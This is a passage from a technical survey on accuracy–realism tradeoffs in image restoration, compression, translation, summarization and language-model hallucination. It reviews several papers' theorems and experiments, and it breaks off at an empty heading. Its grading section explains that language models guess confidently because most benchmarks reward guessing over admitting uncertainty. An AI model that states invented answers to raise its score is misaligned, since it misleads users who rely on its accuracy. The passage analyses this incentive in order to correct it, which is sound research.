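*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) uses conditional divergence to study hallucinations in restored images, meaning realistic details that aren't in the original. It measures the uncertainty of the error rather than its size, i.e. how unpredictable the difference between output and truth remains given the observation. The measure is entropy power, e^(2h/d)/(2πe), where h is the entropy of the error given the observation and d is the number of dimensions. For a single normally distributed error, this equals the variance. The paper calls the entropy power of the truth, given the observation, the inherent uncertainty of the problem.

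Cohen and colleagues derive their lower bound from the entropy power inequality, under which the entropy power of a sum or difference of two independent quantities is at least the sum of their entropy powers. Given the observation, the output and the truth are independent, so the error, which is their difference, has at least the inherent uncertainty plus any uncertainty from the program's own randomness. A program without randomness adds none, while a program with perfect conditional realism draws from the posterior and adds the inherent uncertainty a second time, so the total is at least twice the inherent uncertainty. For levels of realism in between, they use the Rényi divergence, a measure of mismatch, to derive a bound that rises smoothly from one to two times the inherent uncertainty.

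In the normal example, the inherent uncertainty is 0.50. Adding random noise to the posterior mean makes the outputs more realistic in the conditional sense. The uncertainty rises to 0.625 if the noise has half the posterior's standard deviation, and to 1.00 if it has the full standard deviation.

Low uncertainty in this sense doesn't imply faithfulness. A program that returned the same gray square for every photograph would have the least possible uncertainty, because subtracting a known image from the truth doesn't make the truth any less predictable. Cohen and colleagues connect their result to accuracy by proving that an unbiased program's squared error per dimension is never below its uncertainty. This gives the squared error a lower bound that rises, which doesn't by itself prove that the least achievable error rises. The argument from posterior sampling does prove that for squared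 error.

They also report that the tradeoff is harsher in higher dimensions. With a Rényi divergence of 1, their formula gives a minimum of 1.04 times the inherent uncertainty in one dimension and 1.75 times in a hundred. This is partly because the divergence adds up across independent dimensions, so a total of 1 over a hundred dimensions requires a much closer match in each.

In tests on enlarging photographs and filling in missing regions, no program combined low uncertainty with high perceptual quality. The main tests used automatic ratings of image quality and an upper bound on the uncertainty, so their results are consistent with the theorem, but they did not measure the quantities in it.

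### Instability without randomness

Many restoration programs always return the same output for the same input, so they can't sample from a posterior. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, proved that such a program can come close to perfect realism for each input only by becoming unstable. They measure stability by the Lipschitz constant K, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. They measure realism by W, the Wasserstein distance between pairs of outputs and inputs and pairs of originals and inputs. Whenever the evidence leaves the original in doubt,

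K ≥ m₁/√W − m₂,

where m₁ and m₂ are positive constants that depend on the problem. As W approaches zero, K grows without limit.

Similar inputs usually have similar posteriors. A random program can return different plausible originals for the same input, but a deterministic program returns only one, so it can only spread them over neighboring inputs. To match the posterior closely, it must jump between quite different images when the input changes very slightly.

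A program can be realistic overall without being very sensitive to changes in its input. In the normal example, the perfectly realistic program multiplies the reading by 0.71, so its output changes by only 0.71 times as much as the reading. The theorem applies only when the outputs must also fit their individual inputs.

Ohayon and colleagues tested popular super-resolution programs by changing each input pixel by at most one gray level, which is practically invisible. When a program's outputs matched the joint distribution better, they tended to change more, though the main charts omit some programs that lie far from the tradeoff. In another test, they ran 1,000 small, noisy photographs of faces through GFPGAN, a program that produces realistic restored faces. They then made barely visible changes to the inputs to try to make a classifier label the restored faces as female. The share with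 that label rose from 63% to 72%. For a program trained only for accuracy, which produces blurrier faces, the share fell from 59% to 57%.

These experiments show that the instability can change decisions made from restored images. We can't use the theorem to predict how large the instability will be in a particular program, because nobody knows the constants for natural images.

### Compression and shared randomness

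In restoration, the degradation determines what evidence is available, whereas in compression, a sender who sees the original chooses what to transmit within a limit on the number of bits. The lowest achievable error depends on this limit, called the rate, and on how realistic the output must be. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) gives the formula for a normally distributed signal. With a variance of 1 and half a bit per sample, the minimum errors are 0.50 and 0.586, the same as for the noisy reading.

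| Bits per sample | Least squared error | Each sample realistic | Whole sequence realistic, no shared randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.586 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.268 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0635 | 0.125 |

The last two columns give the least error at perfect realism when each sample has to look genuine by itself and when the whole sequence has to look genuine. For example, a thousand coin tosses that all show the same randomly chosen face can pass a test of each toss separately but fail a test of the whole sequence. If only the individual samples have to look genuine, the extra error shrinks from 17% at half a bit to under 2% at two bits, but if the whole sequence has to, the error doubles at every rate.

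The doubling assumes that the sender and receiver share no source of randomness. If they share an unlimited supply of random numbers, the sender knows which random choices the receiver will make and can adapt the message to them. The error under the whole-sequence requirement then falls to the single-sample figure, from 1.000 to 0.586 at half a bit. Shared randomness makes no difference for single samples. Stavrou, Serra and Kountouris (2026), in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, point out that an unlimited supply is an idealization, since real systems share finite random seeds.

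The theory is far from complete. According to Chen and Khisti, researchers have a full formula for the whole-sequence requirement only under squared error and squared Wasserstein-2 distance. For conditional realism given the transmitted message, they have a computable formula only when there is no shared randomness.

The definition of realism is also open to question. Liang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, object that the field assumes a divergence measures perceptual quality instead of deriving this from the purpose of compression. They derive a divergence term by changing that purpose so that the receiver can produce any member of a set of acceptable equivalents instead of having to reproduce the original. Their derivation therefore supports the usual definition only for users who don't mind which member they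 get.

### When a classifier reads the output

Restored images often go to a classifier, such as one that reads license plates. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, add the classifier's error rate as a third goal. They prove that the lowest achievable error rate never rises as the limits on distortion and divergence loosen, and that for a fixed classifier it is also convex in those limits. They conclude that no program can minimize all three quantities at once. But as with Blau and Michaeli's Theorem 3, these properties alone don't establish a conflict.

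An ideal classifier designed with knowledge of how the degradation works provably does at least as well on the degraded image as on any restored version, because restoration adds no information about the original. Restoration can still help a fixed classifier trained only on clean images.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Lossy Compression with Data, Perception, and Classification Constraints*, found a setting where realism and classification don't conflict. They limit the number of bits but not the distortion, and measure classification by how much uncertainty about the label remains after seeing the output. For two-valued and normally distributed signals, requiring perfect overall realism doesn't increase the number of bits needed.

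In the normal case, rescaling the output until its variance matches the genuine signal's loses no information about the label, because the rescaling is reversible. But it does change the squared error, and Wang and colleagues find that the conflict returns once they also limit distortion. They attribute the difference between this problem and restoration to noise. With enough bits, a sender can transmit the original exactly and satisfy every goal, but a restorer can't recover what the noise has destroyed.

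The absence of conflict also depends on their measure of classification. The earlier program that swaps cats and dogs preserves all the information about which animal was in the original, since anyone who knows about the swap can reverse it. By this measure its outputs are as good as the originals, but a person who doesn't know about the swap would name the wrong animal every time.

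## The same theorem for translated text

A good translation keeps the meaning of its source and reads as if someone had written it in the target language. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) adapted Blau and Michaeli's theorem to these two goals, the most direct transfer of the image result to language. They object to the common practice of ranking translation systems by a single score because they think no single score can fully reward both goals.

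### Accuracy and naturalness

Flamich and colleagues measure inaccuracy with a function Δ of the source text, a human reference translation and the system's translation. Δ is lowest when the system's translation means the same as the reference. A system's accuracy is the average of −Δ over source texts and any randomness in the system. Nearly all automatic metrics fit this definition. BLEU and chrF count the words or characters that a translation shares with the reference, without using the source. Quality-estimation metrics score the translation against the source alone. The neural metric Comet uses all three texts. Accuracy here is faithfulness to the evidence, because the source is the only evidence the system has. BLEU and chrF, however, only measure agreement with one translator's version of the source.

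Naturalness is −D(Q, R), where D is a divergence, Q is the distribution of the system's outputs over all source texts, and R is a distribution of text in the target language. A system is perfectly natural if no observer can reliably tell its outputs from text drawn from R. As with images, a system that ignores its input and prints random German news sentences can be perfectly natural.

Restoration needs no separate R, because the original image is both the right answer and an example of a genuine image. A translation has no original in the target language, so someone has to choose the standard. Human translations are one option, but they often contain "translationese", the traces that a source language leaves in translated text. Flamich and colleagues generally prefer text that people composed in the target language. The uncertainty also differs, because blur destroys information, while a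 translation system receives the whole source text and the uncertainty is mainly about which of several acceptable wordings the human translator chose.

Let A(N) be the highest accuracy that any system can reach with a naturalness of at least N. By Theorem 3.1, A(N) never rises as N grows, and it is concave if D is convex in its first argument. The proof is the mixing argument from the image theorem, and no step depends on translation, so the result holds for any system that turns one text into another. Like the image version, the theorem also allows a flat curve, so it does not prove that more naturalness ever requires less accuracy.

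### What makes the conflict strict

To show that the curve isn't flat, Flamich and colleagues consider the most accurate system under some Δ, whose outputs follow a distribution Q*. This system is perfectly natural only if R equals Q*. Anyone free to choose R could remove the conflict by setting R to Q*, which would make the most accurate system natural by definition.

They rule this out on principle. Q* depends on the source language and the source texts, and they find it absurd that the standard for natural German should differ between translations from English and from Japanese. If people choose R without regard to the translation data, it can equal Q* only by coincidence, which they call "exceedingly unlikely in practice". The conflict therefore depends on how one defines naturalness. The argument also doesn't show how large the conflict is. Flamich and colleagues expect a mild tradeoff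 between close languages such as Spanish and Catalan, and a more pronounced one between German and Japanese.

Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is natural English but loses the information that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the German sentences are about a woman and half about a man, while in original English 98% of such sentences leave the gender out, 1% say "female" and 1% say "male". A system that always states the gender correctly loses no information, but its total variation from original English is 0.98. If a system states the gender correctly in a share q of sentences, where q is at least 2%, and leaves it out of the remaining 1 − q, its total variation is q − 0.02. Reducing the total variation by 0.1 therefore means losing the gender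 in another 10% of sentences.

The conflict in this example disappears if Δ doesn't penalize the missing gender. Then "My teacher is nice" is as accurate as the longer version, and a system that states the gender 2% of the time is perfectly accurate and perfectly natural. Flamich and colleagues know of no current metric that explicitly checks for such distinctions. With ties like these, R only has to match one of many equally accurate systems, which is much more likely than matching a single best one.

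When R is independent of the source texts, translations can also differ from it in subject matter, which has little to do with style. Suppose 5% of the German sources mention the Bundestag, but only 0.1% of original English sentences do. An accurate system will mention it 5% of the time, so its total variation distance from original English is at least 0.049, however idiomatic its sentences are. Removing this gap without mistranslating would require choosing English texts on the same subjects as the sources. Flamich and colleagues allow different standards for different domains, but matching the subjects closely makes R depend on the source texts, which violates their principle.

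They also treat the case where R is the distribution of human translations. In Theorem B.1, which generalizes Blau and Michaeli's Theorem 1, they prove that if the source doesn't fully determine the human translation, no Δ can guarantee that the most accurate system stays perfectly natural under every small change in the data. Suppose translators state the teacher's gender 10% of the time, and Δ counts every departure from the translator's wording as an error. Always writing "My teacher is nice" gives an error rate of 10% and a total variation of 0.10. Matching the translators' habits raises the error rate to 18%. But if Δ accepts both wordings, neither system makes any errors. Theorem B.1 doesn't exclude this tie because it concerns a single most accurate system.

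### 1,024 translations of each sentence

Computing A(N) exactly would require a search over all possible systems, so Flamich and colleagues approximated it. They used the English–German test set of WMT24, the 2024 edition of an annual translation competition, and had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash produce 1,024 translations of each sentence. They scored accuracy with chrF in one experiment and Comet in another. For naturalness, they used the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) under Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. For each sentence, they picked the candidate with the highest value of

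accuracy + w × log-probability,

and averaged the two scores over all sentences. Varying the weight w from 0.0001 to 10,000 gave a curve.

The curves for both metrics fall and are concave, which Flamich and colleagues take as confirmation of the theorem. However, their method guarantees this shape. At each weight, the chosen translations maximize the weighted sum of the two averages over every possible selection of one candidate per sentence. The resulting points always lie on a falling, concave curve unless they coincide, so random scores would produce one too. The experiment does show that the points didn't coincide, which means the candidate with the best accuracy score was not always the most probable one, but this is unsurprising with 1,024 candidates per sentence and imperfect metrics.

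The height of the curve is also uncertain. Flamich and colleagues say that their procedure always makes the attainable region look too large, because it picks the best candidate after scoring it against the reference translation, which a real system doesn't have. But the procedure also considers only 1,024 attempts by one model, so it may miss better translations and make the region look too small. The true frontier could therefore lie on either side of the estimate.

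All the systems in WMT24 fell below the estimated curve, and those that human judges ranked highest were closer to it. For three language pairs, annotators had also marked each error and its severity. Flamich and colleagues sorted these into adequacy errors, which change the meaning, and fluency errors. Weaker systems with better adequacy also had better fluency, but among the best systems, higher adequacy tended to go with lower fluency, most clearly for English–German and Japanese–Chinese. Unbabel's system, which its developers had clearly tuned for Comet, led the automatic rankings and had strong adequacy, but its fluency suffered and human judges preferred other systems.

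This matches what Blau and Michaeli found with 16 super-resolution programs, but part of the pattern follows from how one selects the best systems. If no system in a group beats another on both scores, then higher adequacy must go with lower fluency within that group, whether or not the group is near any theoretical limit. Across all systems, the two scores mostly rank systems in the same order. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, compared every pair of systems in five sets of human ratings and found that adequacy and fluency ranked 26% to 33% of the pairs in opposite order, compared with about half for two unrelated rankings. For the 2024 English–German systems, the figure was 28% (38 of 136 pairs).

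The mix of competing systems also matters. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, point out that the systems in these competitions are a small, filtered sample that varies by year and language pair. If the systems differ a lot in adequacy but little in fluency, adequacy will dominate the overall human ranking. When they reweighted the systems to change this balance, the ranking of automatic metrics changed in a 2023 Chinese–English set but stayed largely stable in the 2024 English–German set.

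### Log-perplexity as a measure of naturalness

Log-perplexity is the negative of the average log-probability per token, so predictable text scores low. It is easy to compute, but a low value does not imply a small divergence. Flamich and colleagues show that the average negative log-probability of a system's outputs under a model of R equals the KL divergence from R plus the entropy of the outputs, which measures how varied they are. A system can therefore lower its score by being less varied. In the running example, 70% of correct answers are "A" and 30% are "B". A system that matches these proportions scores 0.61, while one that always says "A" gets a better score of 0.36, even though its total variation from those proportions is 0.30.

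To avoid this, Flamich and colleagues define D as the absolute difference between the system's log-perplexity and that of genuine text. They used 20,000 entries from German news as the genuine text. Under this definition, the matching system has a distance of zero, and the one that always outputs "A" has a distance of 0.25. This D is convex, so both parts of Theorem 3.1 hold.

It still isn't a true divergence, because quite different distributions can have the same average. The earlier signal, for example, takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. A program that outputs 1 with probability 80% and 0 with probability 20% has exactly the same average log-probability as the genuine signal. Its distance from the genuine signal is therefore zero, even though the total variation between them is 0.40. The argument for a strict conflict requires a D that is zero only when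 the distributions are identical. With this D, the most accurate system could be "perfectly natural" just by matching one number. Every system that Flamich and colleagues examined in the experiment had a higher log-perplexity than genuine news, but that result doesn't follow from the theorem.

Flamich and colleagues show that an average of human fluency ratings can serve as a rough estimate of a distance if genuine text always gets a perfect score. But the average doesn't fall when a system keeps repeating one flawless sentence, and NIQE has a similar weakness for images.

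Log-perplexity also tracks human judgments of fluency only loosely. Shayegh and colleagues tested a later model, Gemma 3 4B, on pairs of systems in which one ranked higher on adequacy and the other on fluency. The model's log-perplexity agreed with the human fluency ranking 62% of the time and with the adequacy ranking the other 38%. A perfect measure of fluency would always agree with the fluency ranking.

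Trained classifiers come closer to the ideal observer in the definition. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kong and Macken in which classifiers distinguished human translations from those of language models almost perfectly. An ideal observer would do at least as well, so the total variation between the two kinds of text in that study must be close to 1. By this measure, the language models' translations were far from perfectly natural, even with human translations as the standard.

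### Single sentences

Flamich and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't define naturalness for a single sentence, and that many individual translations are both perfectly accurate and fluent. "My female teacher is nice" is a possible English sentence, and under the theory a system is at fault only if it produces such sentences too often. The theorem therefore can't be used to determine whether a particular source sentence forces a choice between meaning and style.

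There is separate evidence about that choice. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, compared different translations of the same source sentence. For "I issued you a refund of the book", human ratings (out of 25) gave these scores to three German versions:

| Translation of "issued" | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| "gab" (gave) | 23.0 | 25.0 |
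| "habe … ausgestellt" | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| "stellte … aus" (formal past tense) | 25.0 | 23.0 |

In the competition data, accuracy and fluency were negatively correlated among translations of most source sentences, but across the whole collection the correlation was positive, at 0.39. Both can be true because some source sentences are easier to translate, and translations of those sentences tend to score well on both measures.

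Lim and colleagues explain the negative correlation with Bayes' rule. The probability of a translation given its source is proportional to the probability of the source given the translation, which they use to measure accuracy, times the probability of the translation by itself, which they use to measure fluency. If a translator considers only versions with about the same high probability given the source, this product is roughly constant, so one factor must fall as the other rises. This explains a tradeoff among the shortlisted translations, but it doesn't rule out a translation outside the list that is best on both. It also may not explain the tradeoff in human ratings. When Lim and colleagues compared, sentence by sentence, the strength of the tradeoff measured by probabilities with its strength in human ratings, they found practically no correlation.

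Editing translations for style gives mixed results, as one would expect if some start close to a frontier and others far from it. *The Art of Asking* (2025) had translated prompts rewritten to sound more natural and scored 100 of them in each of 12 languages with an automatic translation metric. Scores fell in seven languages and rose in five. Basque, which had the lowest initial score, gained the most, 2.9 points. But Latvian, which had the next lowest, lost almost a point, and Greek, which started much higher, gained 1.7.

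### Summaries and answers based on documents

For summaries, *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (Arda and Yener, 2025) proves a tradeoff between a different pair of goals, brevity and completeness. It derives a lower bound on the length of a summary, relative to its source, for a given average distortion, where distortion is any measure of how much the summary's content differs from the source's. The bound is convex and, unless it is zero throughout, falls strictly as the allowed distortion grows, until it reaches zero. In the paper's toy example with four equally likely texts, a summarizer can achieve zero distortion at up to 75% of the original length, a distortion of 0.25 at 50%, or a distortion of 0.75 at 25%. The framework contains no measure of whether a summary sounds natural or pleases a reader. In a talk with the same title as the translation paper, Flamich (2025) lists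 as an open question an extension that would cover summarization.

In *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, Yang, Si and Lin (2025) address a conflict they observed in existing systems that answer from documents. Faithfulness here means consistency with a supplied passage. Expressiveness covers engaging the user, varying the language and using the passage naturally instead of copying it. When a model always picks its most probable next word, its answers tend to be faithful but stiff, and random sampling makes them livelier but less faithful.

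The method, CoDe, computes the next-word probabilities twice, once with the passage and once without it, and blends the two. The passage gets more weight when the model is more confident with it than without it, or when the two sets of probabilities differ strongly. A second step, reranking, favors words closely related to the passage. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, an older model, on a set of information-seeking dialogues.

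| Method | Creative use of the passage | Answers judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable word | 30.0 | 86.9% |
| Random sampling (top-k) | 34.5 | 75.3% |
| Context-aware decoding, which amplifies the passage's influence | 21.7 | 90.4% |
| CoDe | 29.9 | 90.8% |
| CoDe without reranking | 33.9 | 85.5% |

CoDe is more faithful than always picking the most probable word, is about as creative, and scores higher on language variety. Five annotators compared the two methods on 200 dialogues and preferred CoDe for naturalness 1.5 times as often. But a tradeoff remains within CoDe, since removing its reranking step raises the creativity score by 4.0 points and lowers the share of faithful answers by 5.3 percentage points.

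CoDe's improvement on both goals only shows that the older methods fell short of any frontier, like the policy in the running example that outputs "A" too rarely. Refuting a claimed conflict would require showing that a single policy achieves the best possible value on both goals, which Yang and colleagues don't attempt. No one has proved that their two goals must conflict, either. A tradeoff between decoding methods may only reflect the limits of those methods, and the translation theorem doesn't settle whether the goals conflict because it concerns the distribution of all outputs, while most of their expressiveness measures score one answer at a time.

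## Matching the distribution of text and inventing facts

Unlike a translation system, a language model that answers from memory has no source text to check its output against, so faithfulness here means faithfulness to the truth. The first stage of training, called pretraining, rewards the model for matching the distribution of a large body of text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a model that succeeds at this, in a sense they define, must state falsehoods at a rate one can estimate from the training data, even if those data contain no errors.

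Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well should give such sentences some probability, because people do write them. But if the model generates one itself, it will almost certainly be false. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, because nobody can work out from other facts whether they are true. The theorem doesn't cover arithmetic, because a model can learn the rules and state correct sums it has never seen.

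### Calibration and missing mass

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to models that generate statements. They group the statements that the model generates with the same probability z. The model is calibrated if, for every z, the average probability of these statements in real text is also z. To measure miscalibration, they average the real distribution within each group and take the total variation distance between the result and the model's distribution.

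This is a weak requirement. The real distribution meets it, but so does a model that generates every plausible statement equally often and is therefore nearly always wrong. The requirement applies to whole statements, whereas most earlier work measured the calibration of single words or answers.

The missing mass is the probability that the next statement from the source of the training data doesn't appear in those data. Nobody can observe it directly, but the Good-Turing estimate approximates it by the share of training statements that appear exactly once. If ten reports about lunches include one lunch four times, another three times and three others once each, the estimate is 30%. If we remove one of the ten reports at random, there is a 30% chance that the other nine don't mention the same lunch, so 30% is a natural guess for the next report too. Ten reports are too few for a reliable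 estimate, but the error shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n reports.

### Why a calibrated model invents facts

In its simplest form, the theorem gives a lower bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

Suppose the training data contain a million lunch reports, and 300,000 of them describe a lunch that appears only once. Suppose also that there are 10 million true lunches and a trillion plausible false ones. The last two terms are then 0.003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model must invent a lunch at least 29% of the time.

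The proof has three steps.

1. A calibrated model gives the unseen statements, taken together, nearly as much probability as real text does. Averaging within groups can shift some of this probability to seen statements, but only a little, because the unseen ones vastly outnumber them. Miscalibration can lower the total by at most its own size.
2. Very little of this probability falls on true statements, because the model can't tell which unseen statements are true and far more of them are false.
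3. The rest must fall on falsehoods. The Good-Turing estimate then replaces the missing mass, which nobody can observe.

The second step assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in real text. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity, and they also prove weaker bounds that allow some statements to be more likely than others. But if many people eat the same lunch every Tuesday, a model can learn their habits, and the bound may no longer be useful. The theorem also assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, and Kalai and Vempala concede that documents with several facts might lower the minimum rate.

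A simple model nearly reaches the bound. It repeats a randomly chosen lunch from the training data 70% of the time and otherwise makes one up. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and about 30% of its statements are false. If it only repeated lunches from the training data, it would never state a falsehood, but its miscalibration would be 0.30, because 30% of real reports describe lunches that aren't in the training data and it would never produce one. If it made up a lunch 10% of the time, about 10% of its statements would be false and its miscalibration would be 0.20. In each case the falsehood rate and the miscalibration add up to about 30%, so under these assumptions reducing either by a point raises the other by a point.

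The bound differs by type of fact. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about lunches report something that appears nowhere else, which would put the minimum rate of invention for such statements near 50%. A published article usually appears in many reference lists and on its authors' web pages. The missing mass for references is therefore low, and the theorem gives no reason for a model to invent them. Models have often done so anyway. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one cause, since a model has to store many facts in its parameters. Looking up references in a database could prevent these errors.

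### Giving up calibration

The theorem leaves open whether a model could avoid falsehoods by being badly calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that this almost always requires the model to say nothing new. They call a model innovative if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. A model that states falsehoods must be innovative, because the framework assumes that the training data are all true. They prove that the converse almost always holds. If K is the largest possible number of true statements and U is the number of statements outside the training data, an innovative model has at least a 1 − K/U chance of giving some probability to falsehoods.

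The proof starts with any unseen statement that the model might generate. By regularity, this statement is no more likely to be true than any other unseen statement. At most K of the U unseen statements are true, so the chance that this one is true is at most K/U.

They also prove a lower bound on the share of the model's new statements that are false. With probability at least 1 − δ, that share is at least 1 − K/(δU). In the lunch example, K is 10 million and U is about a trillion, so with 99% probability, at least 99.9% of new statements are false. The bound doesn't depend on calibration, so making the model less calibrated reduces its falsehoods only by making it produce fewer new statements.

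The result also needs less regularity. It assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but not that they have the same expected frequency. Without the assumption about frequency, the correction term in Kalai and Vempala's bound grows with the size of the training data. In the lunch example it would reach about 1,000, which makes the bound useless because no rate can exceed 1. Das and Srivastava show that, even without that assumption, no amount of training data eliminates falsehoods in an innovative model. Their result is much weaker when they express it in terms of missing mass, because the missing mass is then divided by K + 1, or about 10 million in this example.

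The close link between novelty and falsehood comes largely from the regularity assumption, under which nothing the model has learned helps it distinguish new truths from new falsehoods. The assumption fails for a model that can do arithmetic or check its statements. Das and Srivastava note that feedback on outputs might reduce hallucination while innovation continues. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the few words before it. The share of new outputs closely tracked the share that people and language models judged not to be reviews. The experiment tested whether text was recognizable as a review, so it provides little evidence about invented facts in modern models.

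### From generating answers to classifying them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a more general bound by comparing two tasks, generating valid text and recognizing it. They set up a test in which half of the examples come from real text, which they assume to be valid, and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. It accepts a text if it would generate that text with a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. Let m be the share of examples that it misclassifies, and V the number of valid texts. Then

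rate of generated errors ≥ 2m − V/E − δ.

Here δ, a weak measure of miscalibration, is the difference between how often texts above the threshold occur in the model's output and how often they occur in real text.

The factor of two comes from looking separately at the classifier's two kinds of mistake.

- If the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/E. The test includes it with a probability of only 1/(2E), so it adds at least twice as much to the rate of generated errors as to m.
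- Suppose the classifier rejects valid texts that make up a share b of real text. They add b/2 to m, because only half of the test comes from real text. The model must generate texts below the threshold at least b − δ of the time. At most V/E of that can be valid, since there are at most V valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The remaining b − V/E − δ must be errors.

The same bound holds for questions, with V and E counting the valid and wrong answers to each question. Suppose a model has memorized the birthdays of 80% of the people it is asked about and has never seen the birthdays of the other 20%, so it spreads its guesses for them evenly over 365 dates. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. The classifier is therefore wrong on half of the examples about these people, and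 m is 10%. The bound gives an error rate of at least 19.7%, and the true rate is 19.9%.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model produced texts above the threshold too often or too rarely compared with real text, multiplying all their probabilities by a constant would lower its training loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment will therefore have a δ near zero once training has settled.

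Kalai and colleagues prove that including plenty of "I don't know" answers in the training data doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model abstains as often as the people who wrote the training text, regardless of which facts it has learned. If writers answer "I don't know" to 10% of questions about birthdays, the model can give that answer 10% of the time and still invent dates for 90% of the people missing from its training data. The minimum error rate is again close to the share of facts that appear once, and abstentions don't count toward that share. If the share is 20%, there are a billion training examples and δ is zero, the exact bound is 18.9%.

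Missing facts are only one source of classification errors. A model that looks only at the previous two words can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "completely out of". If the sentence is equally likely to start with "She" or "He", the model will be wrong at least half the time. This bound doesn't require calibration, because each sentence has exactly one valid ending and the model can't abstain. Unlike errors about unseen birthdays, which no model can deduce, this error would disappear with a better model.

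### Grading and guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements, so the calibration bounds need not apply to a finished chatbot. Kalai and Vempala point to OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that finished models still guess because most tests reward guessing.

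Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Of ten popular tests the group examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave very little. When abstaining earns nothing, a model with probability c of being right scores c points on average if it answers and zero if it abstains, so it should answer however small c is. This proves that abstaining is never the best policy for a developer who cares only about the score, but not that every model trained on such tests will guess.

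A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c)L,

which is positive only if c is greater than L/(1 + L). To make abstaining the best choice whenever confidence is below t, we set L/(1 + L) equal to t and get

L = t/(1 − t).

| Confidence needed to answer | Penalty for a wrong answer |
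|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

In the running example, the evidence makes A 70% likely. With a penalty of 1, answering "A" has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the system should answer. With a penalty of 3, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it should abstain. The break-even penalty is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The system could reply "70% A" instead of choosing between answering "A" and abstaining, but this would help only if the grader gave credit for stated probabilities.

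The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the mistake would do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. They recommend stating the penalty in the question, so that the same model can guess when mistakes aren't penalized and abstain when the penalty is high. Otherwise, a model that abstains often will score better than one that guesses often under some penalties and worse under others.

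### Karpowicz's impossibility theorem

The bounds so far come from what a model hasn't learned. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for a limit in how a model combines what it already knows. The paper treats the model's internal components as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and each competing to influence the answer. An ideal answer would have four properties:

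- The components report what they know truthfully.
- The combined answer is no more confident than their contributions justify.
- Every component with relevant knowledge takes part.
- The answer is the best one that the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz proves that when the components compete to assert a relevant fact they all hold, no method of combining them can guarantee all four. The proof relies on the Green-Laffont theorem, a result from economics about auctions whose payments have to balance. Without such competition, the conflict can disappear.

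In a second version, the components assign probabilities to the next word, and the conflict arises when they assign different probabilities to the word that actually comes next. Suppose two components give that word probabilities of 90% and 50%. Under the usual logarithmic loss, their average forecast of 70% has a loss of 0.36, while the average of their separate losses is 0.40. Karpowicz treats this apparent improvement of 0.04 as unearned confidence. If both components had assigned 70%, the two losses would be equal.

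A third version concerns transformers, the usual architecture of language models, which add up scores from different components. By the paper's calculation, this addition always produces some excess confidence. But the amount depends on how one divides the model into components, even though that choice doesn't affect the output.

In this paper, "hallucination" means excess confidence of this kind. Karpowicz states that the theorem doesn't prove that an output must be false, and that a correct answer can also come with excess confidence. The theorem therefore sets no minimum rate of false statements.

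The paper's opening example comes closer to a conflict between truth and preference. A model has information that two countries held talks and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but has no information about the outcome. An answer that stated exactly this would be truthful and would use all of the model's information. Karpowicz objects that users may find such an answer less satisfying than an invented agreement with specific tariff cuts. Some users may well prefer the invention, but this is an assumption that the theorem doesn't establish.

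### What declining to answer costs

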